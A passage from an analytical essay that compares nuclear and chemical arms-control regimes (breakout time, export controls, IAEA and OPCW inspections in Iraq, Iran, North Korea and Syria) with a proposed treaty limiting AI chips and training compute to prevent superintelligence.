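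Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. On 28 September older UN resolutions requiring Iran to stop all enrichment came back into force at the request of Britain, France and Germany, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement in November. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked to inspect them. Three weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

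In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Its inspectors had visited only one site since the attacks in February, the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. On 9 September the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Iran International's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council for first time* (2026).

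The agency's report of 13 November contained little new information. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors still could not verify the 440.9 kg of 60% uranium or find the other 8,599.6 kg. Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that someone had diverted nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency is "increasingly concerned" about the new Isfahan plant. In its June report, the agency had said it didn't know the plant's exact location.

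Each side blames the other for the standoff. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board in November that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had told the board that full inspections would have to wait for an end to attacks and threats, and for guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, has since said that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports.

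This history favors the caps over what followed them. Iran stayed about a year from a bomb while the deal held, and the deal collapsed because the United States left it, not because Iran secretly evaded the limits. The strikes destroyed far more equipment than the deal had put into storage, and they may have lengthened the breakout time considerably. But inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, and now anyone estimating the breakout time has to guess where the uranium is and whether Iran has any working centrifuges.

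### Two years on sixteen chips

The MIRI draft has its own breakout time, the two years that 16 unmonitored H100 chips would need to reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations. But the limit is measured in arithmetic operations, while everyone else cares about what the resulting model can do.

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number falls to a third every year. On that assumption, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²³ next year. In December 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold a year, with a wide range of uncertainty. If r is the annual rate and t the number of years, the 16 chips would need 731 ÷ rᵗ days to match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations at the start:

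| Years after the start | At 3x a year | At 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 731 days | 731 days |
| 1 | 244 days | 122 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3.4 days |

The formal limit would not have changed, and the same chips would still need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but a cheater would need fewer operations to train an equally capable model. Training a model that matches today's 10²⁴-operation models would take less than 10²² operations, where the draft's reporting rules begin, after about 4.2 years at the threefold rate or 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. A developer could then train it openly, as long as the work did not break the draft's separate rules on research.

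The table depends heavily on the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months but could not rule out five months or fourteen. That range is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. After three years of twofold annual improvement, the 16 chips would still need three months, compared with less than a day if the improvement were tenfold.

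The average may also overstate what a small secret project could gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the largest improvements help mainly at large scale, and that progress for small models has been much slower than people had assumed.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations about sevenfold by itself. That is roughly two years of average progress. They worry more about such jumps than about the steady trend, because inspectors would get little warning. AI systems that speed up AI research could also raise the rate of progress.

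The draft would address this by restricting research on better training methods. If that worked, the rate would fall and the table would be too pessimistic, so the table is better read as an estimate of what happens if the research ban fails or comes late. Some of the erosion will happen anyway, because developers will keep improving their methods until an agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their limit by then could be much more capable than today's models of the same size.

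The other remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Baker suggests updating any compute threshold so that it still covers high-risk development as algorithms improve. This would work for a few years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, preserving the two-year margin would mean cutting the limit of 16 unmonitored chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. If progress continued, inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

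### Fixed work and shrinking work

Enriching uranium does not get easier in the same way. The function V depends only on the percentages of uranium-235, so producing 1 kg at 90% with the same feed and tails takes 193 units of separative work on any machine. A treaty drafter in 2015 could calculate the separative work needed to get from 3.67% to weapons grade and know it would be the same in 2030.

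Better centrifuges shorten breakout time for uranium too. Iran's newer centrifuges do several times as much work as its oldest ones, so the 2015 deal specified the type as well as the number. A cap on the number alone would have weakened as Iran replaced its old machines. Breakout time also falls if bomb designers learn to use less material.

A better centrifuge is like a faster chip, because both do the same work in less time. The MIRI draft allows for this by counting chips in H100-equivalents. A better algorithm reduces the amount of work needed, and no one has a reliable unit for measuring that reduction. A developer can also email a better training method to another country, whereas Iran had to build its new centrifuges in workshops, some of which inspectors once monitored.

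Breakout time for uranium also has a definite end point, because physicists know roughly how much material a bomb needs. AI has no known comparable end point, so the two years in the MIRI draft measure only how long it takes to reach a threshold that the draft itself sets.

### The nearest thing to 60% uranium

Models trained before any agreement are the obvious candidates. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download the weights of either and get a model trained with four or five times as many operations as the draft would allow in a new training run, without using any chips for training.

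It is unclear how close gpt-oss-120B brings its users to a forbidden system, because the computation needed to train a dangerous model is uncertain. gpt-oss-120B would represent half the work if the total were 10²⁵ operations, but only 0.5% if it were 10²⁷. With uranium, by contrast, governments know that enrichment to 60% completes 98% of the work of reaching weapons grade.

Training operations also carry forward less reliably than enrichment does. Iran could enrich all of its 60% uranium to weapons-grade, except for what goes into tails. But a model has a fixed number of weights, and at some point more training stops improving it much, so developers who want a much better model often start again with a larger one. The old model can still speed up the new training run, for instance by writing or checking training material, and it isn't used up in the process.

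Further training of an existing model is the closest match to the short final step. DeepSeek made R1 from its earlier model V3, and the extra training made it much better at mathematics and programming. According to the draft's rounded figures, V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ in total, about a quarter of which was the extra training. Without an exception, the draft would allow only 10²³ operations of further training, which would probably have prevented R1.

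That allowance is about 2% of the work that went into gpt-oss-120B. By coincidence, uranium enriched to 60% also needs only the last 2% of the work to reach weapons grade. That work turns material that a country would struggle to use in a weapon into material that suits one well. In AI, 2% more training may add almost nothing, or it may teach a model to use abilities it already had. Scher and colleagues list better use of fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training for a particular purpose) among the innovations that could endanger their agreement.

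Governments also have fewer ways to get rid of an existing model. In 2015 Iran shipped its surplus uranium to Russia and no longer had it. If a company handed over the weights of a popular open model, other people would still have thousands of copies.

Idle chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, but they affect breakout time most. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at half its theoretical maximum speed for 8-bit arithmetic, could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. It could perform 10²⁶, the threshold in the California and New York laws, in about twelve days. Planning the run and preparing the data would take longer, but a country could do much of that before it expelled the inspectors. The draft's two years therefore apply only to someone hiding 16 chips. A government that seized its own monitored data centres could have a prohibited model within days.

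### Keeping the chips

Scher and colleagues raise this problem. They estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence. Other countries would then have far more time to intervene. They chose the shorter breakout time because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI models and think governments are more likely to accept an agreement that lets them keep their chips. They are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce it, would stop rogue states.

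Their low training limit makes this more defensible. A country that crossed 10²⁴ operations in three hours would have a model no larger than some that people use every day. Reaching superintelligence would presumably take much more training, and inspectors in the building would notice at once if their access ended. The time it takes to get from the legal limit to a dangerous model is therefore part of the breakout time, but nobody knows how long that is, and algorithmic progress shortens it.

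The objection is that early warning helps only if someone can act on it in time. Inspectors reported 60% enrichment in Iran for four years, and governments spent those years on negotiations, sanctions and resolutions before two of them bombed the country. A breakout that took a few weeks would leave no time for most of these responses. The draft's optimism is about rogue states, and it is much less convincing if the country seizing its own data centres is the United States or China, which host the most AI development and would lead the agreement.

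Destroying the chips would treat everyone alike, but it would also shut down services that hospitals, schools and businesses use, and a treaty provides no breakout time if no government will sign it. The Iran deal suggests a middle course, in which governments leave enough chips running to serve existing models and put the rest into monitored storage. A country would then have to reinstall the stored chips in plain view before it could use them. Scher and colleagues also hope that engineers will develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips, which might let inspectors block forbidden training without removing the hardware. Storage needs no new technology, but it delays a country only by the time it takes to reinstall the chips. After the deal collapsed, Iran went from about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium to more than 20,000 installed.

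## Export controls and the bargain with countries that accept inspection

Putting surplus centrifuges or chips into storage slows down a country that already owns them. Export controls apply earlier, while the country still has to buy them abroad. These controls depend on sellers finding out who the buyer is and what the goods are for. Nuclear and chemical suppliers have usually combined the controls with a bargain in which only countries that accept inspection may buy.

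### A condition on nuclear sales

Under Article III(2) of the NPT, no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce fissile material, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved comes under safeguards. Scher and colleagues cite the article as a precedent for embargoes, but it permits trade under safeguards. Their summary leaves out that exception and mentions only the nuclear powers, although the article binds every party.

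The treaty doesn't list the equipment or cover sales made before it existed. In May 1974 India exploded its first nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. Its trigger list covers things made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and centrifuges, and selling any of them triggers a demand for safeguards. Its dual-use list covers industrial goods such as precision machine tools, vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium. Members added this list in 1992, after Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light. Dual-use goods are too common for international inspectors to monitor them all, so the exporter's government checks the customer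 and refuses a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a weapons programme. A member that refuses a dual-use sale tells the others, and they consult it before approving a similar one, so that the buyer can't simply go to another member.

Also in 1992, the members agreed to sell trigger-list items only to states that had put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, not just the imported ones. These rules are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export law. In 2008 the group exempted India from the safeguards requirement, although India has never joined the NPT and keeps its bombs outside inspection. India accepted safeguards on its civilian plants in return. Still, countries that had given up nuclear weapons to get the same trade had reason to feel cheated.

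### How Iraq bought its chemicals

Iraq went to war with Iran in 1980 and wanted large amounts of mustard gas, but it could not yet make the precursors. It bought them through the State Enterprise for Pesticide Production, since a pesticide maker could plausibly need nearly everything it ordered. West German companies supplied laboratories and production equipment. In 1983 a Dutch trading firm sold Iraq about 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the ink solvent, from the Belgian plant of the American company Phillips Petroleum. Few countries then required a licence to export such chemicals, so Iraq could largely buy them legally.

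In March 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iranian soldiers had been attacked with chemical weapons. Several Western governments restricted exports, but each chose its own list of chemicals, and a trader refused in one country could buy in another. Australia proposed that suppliers agree on a common list. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985 and became the Australia Group, which now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. It works much like the nuclear group, with voluntary lists and shared notices of refused exports.

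Iraq got around the early controls. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, shipped the country more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, much of it American, and some of it after the Australia Group began meeting. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005. Iraq also used imported equipment to build its own plants to make several precursors, and in the early 1990s the group began controlling chemical reactors, pumps and valves as well as chemicals. By then Iraq had gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of people in March 1988. It later told UN inspectors that it had made nearly 3,900 tonnes of chemical agents.

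Iraq is a poor test of what export controls can do if they are in place from the start, because by 1985 it already had suppliers and a working factory. A country starting a programme today would face the same control list in 42 countries. Still, Syria built up a stockpile while the Australia Group was operating, and in 2013 it declared about 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors. Nobody can count the programmes that never began because suppliers refused to sell, so the evidence that the group works is mostly indirect.

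Export controls do even less against a small group that buys at home. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than 20 people. It bought its chemicals inside Japan through companies it had set up for the purpose, so no one had to apply for an export licence. The quantities would not have stood out in a large chemical industry. The sect had far more ambitious production plans, which failed more because of accidents and poor workmanship than because it had trouble buying supplies.

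### What members get in return

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also commits parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge if they can. The United Arab Emirates is an example of how this bargain is supposed to work. It gave up enrichment and plutonium separation in a 2009 agreement with the United States, then bought four large reactors from South Korea.

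The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members trade chemicals normally but restricts trade with the four countries that have not joined, Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The threat of losing trade has also swayed large countries. When the US Senate debated the treaty in 1997, the US chemical industry's trade association lobbied for it and warned that staying out could cost chemical companies in the association up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty days before it took effect.

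Many governments think the suppliers have not kept their side of the bargain. Under the NPT, the five countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and more than half a century later all five still have them. Indian officials have called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. There is a similar complaint about chemicals. Australia Group members can refuse a sale to a country that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and passed every inspection. Iran and other developing countries argue that this violates the convention's promise of free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes.

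The longest argument is over whether Article IV includes a right to enrich uranium. Iran says it does, since the article covers the "production" of nuclear energy and reactors need fuel. American governments have replied that the article never mentions enrichment. The US position was milder in 1968, when William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told the Senate that enrichment under safeguards would not in itself violate the treaty. Foster's seems the better reading of the text. Under it, a country may enrich uranium if it can build the plant, but nobody has to sell it one. Since 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has also had special criteria that buyers of enrichment technology must meet.

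### The chip supply chain and Article VI

Advanced AI chips come from fewer suppliers than uranium or thiodiglycol does. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of their main processors, mostly with a process that probably only two or three of its plants use. To print the finest circuits, a factory needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory beside the processor), a market that two or three companies dominate.

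This concentration makes chips seem like a good equivalent of uranium, though it is less permanent than the location of uranium deposits because other companies can learn to make chips. Scher and colleagues note that China is developing its own chip supply chain.

Article VI of their draft would build a supplier regime around these few companies, with different terms for members and outsiders:

| Goods | Within or between member countries | To outsiders |
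|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approved by default, and tracked | Refused by default |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only with the consensus of the Executive Council | Refused by default |
| Other advanced chips and the machines for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The rule for machines is stricter because of how long they last. AI chips are typically useful for a few years, but a factory can make them for much longer. A country might join, build a chip industry with other members' help, and then leave. The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips at enough to replace old ones and allow modest expansion.

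Inspectors would have to work inside the chip factories. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors stood at the gates of each other's former missile plants, weighed departing vehicles and X-rayed some of them. Such checks can detect a missile, but they would not distinguish AI chips from other chips, which look much alike from outside. Inspectors who can examine a chip's design can recognise an AI chip by its large amount of fast memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices, so a plant could go on making phone processors.

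The consensus rule would create a large political problem. It covers transfers within a country as well as between countries, so an American toolmaker would need China's consent to equip an American chip factory. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has never given a rival that kind of power over its members' domestic industry. Smaller countries would object because they would need permission from both powers to build their own chip industries. This would probably lead to a dispute over chip factories like the one over enrichment centrifuges.

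### Treating chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a less demanding proposal, that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. This would keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states without asking the great powers to stop developing AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

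They compare chips with both fissile material and chemical precursors. Chips are hard to make, like enriched uranium, and using more of them produces a more capable model, much as more fissile material can produce a bigger explosion. They report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. Part of that correlation may come from better methods, which developers adopted over the same years that they increased computing power. The comparison with a bomb's yield is also loose, since AI has no known critical mass.

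Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from existing export law in their practical proposals. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned resale. Trusted buyers would not need a licence if they reported every movement of the chips. Officers would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there, and would witness the disposal of broken ones. Chips could also estimate their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points, and shut down if they were in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues say these measures would reduce smuggling but not end it.

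The case of Aum Shinrikyo suggests that the plan is weakest against small groups. Such a group does not need to import thousands of chips if it can rent some at home or download a model someone else has trained. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want separate protection for model weights and safeguards inside AI products. Tracking chips would be more effective against a hostile state, which would need a great many of them to train a leading model.

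They also think China might cooperate. The United States wants Russia to guard its uranium and helped pay for this after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither country gains if a terrorist steals it. The same interest could lead China to keep track of its own chips. But American chip controls are mainly meant to hold China back, which gives Beijing little reason to see them as a shared safety measure.

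### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The best chip China may now buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, which requires a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

For years the rules left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on one in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of such chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented access abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the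 end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

A US rule on chip exports took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved buyers.

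"Significant" means more than 12 million units of what American regulators call total processing performance. The unit is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number:

- One H100: 990 × 16 = 15,840 units
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 758 H100s

The 758 H100s are 47 times the 16 chips that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. At half their maximum speed for 8-bit arithmetic, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run, in about 15 days. The American rule is meant to keep China behind, so it can ignore a lot of computing that a ban on superintelligence could not ignore.

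The same rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled some model weights and let data centres in many countries qualify for more chips by accepting security and reporting requirements. This offer of more chips is closer to the nuclear bargain than anything in the current rules.

Enforcement has been slow even where the law was clear. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, for possible export violations, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. As of mid-November 2026, the department had still not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.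 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot legally be exported to China. If true, the claim would not show how many chips were smuggled, because the companies could have rented them abroad.

China can also get around the controls by making its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese manufacturers were "probably many years behind", though he was defending his government's policy. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build up their own supply. Export controls delay a country's access to goods, but they also give it a reason to produce its own. Iraq responded to them in the same way, by building its own precursor plants.

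### What an AI treaty could offer

The nuclear and chemical bargains work because the reward for joining is different from the weapon. A power station never needs weapons-grade uranium, and an ink maker has no use for mustard gas. AI companies most want to sell more capable general models, which are what a ban on superintelligence would have to stop. Most members of the NPT gave up a bomb they had no plans to build, but a government that joined such a ban would give up the next product of a major industry.

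Scher and colleagues answer that members would keep existing models and narrow systems, and could buy and make AI chips under supervision without provoking other countries. The value of this offer depends on when an agreement starts, since people would keep the models that existed on that day. A later start would make the offer more generous, but it would also make those models harder to supervise, because inspectors would have to worry about how people used them as well as about new training.

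Access to existing models also gives countries little reason to join, because they would have the open ones either way. Chips are the reward that members could withhold, but under the draft, outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries unless the members cut them off.

A more radical answer is that governments would need no reward. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any government that understood superintelligence would want a ban to save its own people's lives. It concedes that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but says the evidence does not support such odds. The bargain matters mainly for governments that don't accept this argument, and they would also put the highest value on the AI they were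 giving up.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed mostly to talk. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries also agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November.

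At the White House on 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no other government is a party.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The reported agreement resembles the understanding Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The dispute over chip exports remained unsettled, according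 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

None of these agreements limits chips, training runs or research. The binding limits on AI precursors are national export rules, which a government can tighten or drop on its own. The American rules don't let China earn access to better chips by accepting inspection. The understanding on military decisions has something in common with the joint promises that would be the first step in MIRI's gradual approach. The next step would be for each country to notify the other of major training runs, but as of early December 2026 neither had announced a plan to do so.

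## Finding undeclared work and responding to violations

If the United States and China began to notify each other of major training runs, each would still wonder which runs the other had left out. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem for the first two decades of the NPT. They checked the material that governments declared and had little chance of finding anything else until the 1991 Gulf War led to stronger inspections.

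### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha nuclear centre, near Baghdad, about twice a year to account for the enriched uranium in its research reactors, and correctly found none missing. But Iraqi engineers were learning to enrich undeclared uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at secret plants elsewhere. Inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed points in declared facilities. The agency could demand a "special inspection" somewhere else, but it needed grounds for suspicion and had no satellites or spies to supply them.

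After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to reveal and give up anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon, and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq denied having a weapons programme. That June, acting on American intelligence, inspectors reached a site near Fallujah as trucks were leaving with large equipment. Iraqi guards fired into the air, but the inspectors still took photographs. The trucks were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with huge electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons at Oak Ridge in the Second World War, and most Western experts thought them too wasteful for anyone to use again. In September another team found documents on bomb design. When the inspectors refused to hand them back, Iraqi soldiers held them in a Baghdad car park for four days.

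In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had also planned to misuse declared material. Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and build one bomb before the inspectors could react. The bombing that began in January 1991 interrupted the work. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this drove governments to strengthen the rules.

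### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, INFCIRC/540, usually called the Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it in addition to its ordinary safeguards agreement must report its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and other specialised equipment, every building on its nuclear sites, and its research on enrichment and reprocessing, even research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors who know what a whole country can make are more likely to notice a purchase or a satellite image that is inconsistent with what the country has reported.

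The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places they don't routinely inspect. They can go to any building on a nuclear site to check for hidden material, with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can visit other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency. Because such visits are fairly ordinary, asking for one is less of an accusation than demanding a special inspection.

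Environmental sampling can reveal nuclear work that a plant's records omit. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Equipment that handles uranium sheds such particles, and each keeps its mix of isotopes. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5% but its dust contains uranium enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain the difference, even if the work that produced the particles stopped years ago. The agency had begun sampling at declared facilities before the protocol, which lets it sample elsewhere too.

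The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Inspectors also depend on governments for many of their leads. According to Baker, they look for secret facilities partly by analysing their own limited information and partly by using tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer. He finds that this system has had no known major failure, but that finding rests on at most a few known attempts to cheat, and the record would not include undiscovered violations.

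### An inspection nobody has asked for

Chemical inspectors also spend most of their time at places that governments have declared. The OPCW planned 200 inspections of civilian industry in 2025, down from about 241 a year before the pandemic. The 2025 plan included 130 inspections of plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The OPCW separately counts its visits to weapons stores, destruction sites and former weapons factories, which totalled 3,518 between 1997 and August 2025, according to an OPCW paper published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

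The Chemical Weapons Convention's power to inspect suspected sites looks stronger than anything the IAEA has. Any member may request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment, but must then satisfy the inspectors in some other way. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of the request.

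No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have preferred to arrange special missions, such as those to Britain after the Salisbury poisoning and to Malaysia, Iraq and Ukraine. Many members are not ready for a challenge inspection. By May 2025, 51 had not named a point of entry for inspectors, which the treaty requires, and 107 had supplied no information about the radio frequencies a team could use.

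A government may hesitate to make such a request because it may have to reveal what its spies know, the accused can demand an inspection in return, and a clean result would help a guilty government whose weapons were somewhere else. The OPCW's secretariat may not start an investigation on its own, as the organization reminded members in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The Additional Protocol avoids much of this trouble by letting nuclear inspectors decide when to ask for access.

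### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the IAEA begin full inspections until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces and took waste samples at the reprocessing plant.

The samples could be dated. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and reprocessing removes the americium that has built up so far. The share of plutonium-241 that has turned into americium after t years is therefore:

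1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

About 4.7% of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 within one year of separation, and 13.5% within three. Measurements of this decay in North Korean samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images also showed two sites that looked like concealed stores for nuclear waste.

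In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the NPT. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. The next year it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium the fuel had produced, and the United States considered bombing the site.

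Under the Agreed Framework with the United States of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant, with inspectors watching, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and kept some 8,000 used fuel rods under seal. It ended after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had given the rest in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006 and five more by the end of 2017, despite increasingly heavy UN sanctions.

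Inspectors found evidence of undeclared nuclear work in North Korea within months, using a few wipe samples. Other governments then had fourteen years to respond before the first nuclear test. For eight of those years, a deal kept fuel rods under seal. This was worthwhile because the rods held enough plutonium for several bombs, but neither the deal nor sanctions made North Korea give up its programme. The NPT has no penalty for leaving, and China, North Korea's main trading partner, was never willing to risk the country's collapse.

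### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid American air strikes. The month before, a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, had killed roughly 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The government denied responsibility but declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had taken them out of the country by the summer of 2014, in the middle of a civil war.

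Syria's declaration was false. OPCW inspectors began finding gaps in it in 2014, and 26 issues remained unresolved by October 2024, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. By then Syria had amended the declaration 20 times. Investigators also found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the treaty. Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW inquiry in 2017. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. This was their most severe collective penalty, and it had little effect on the Syrian government.

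Inspectors got the access they needed only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the old government told investigators about an undeclared site, and the OPCW (2026) reports that a team went there once the new authorities had supplied the information it needed to travel safely. *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations in 2013, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more. The UN disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and called for an apolitical examination of the findings.

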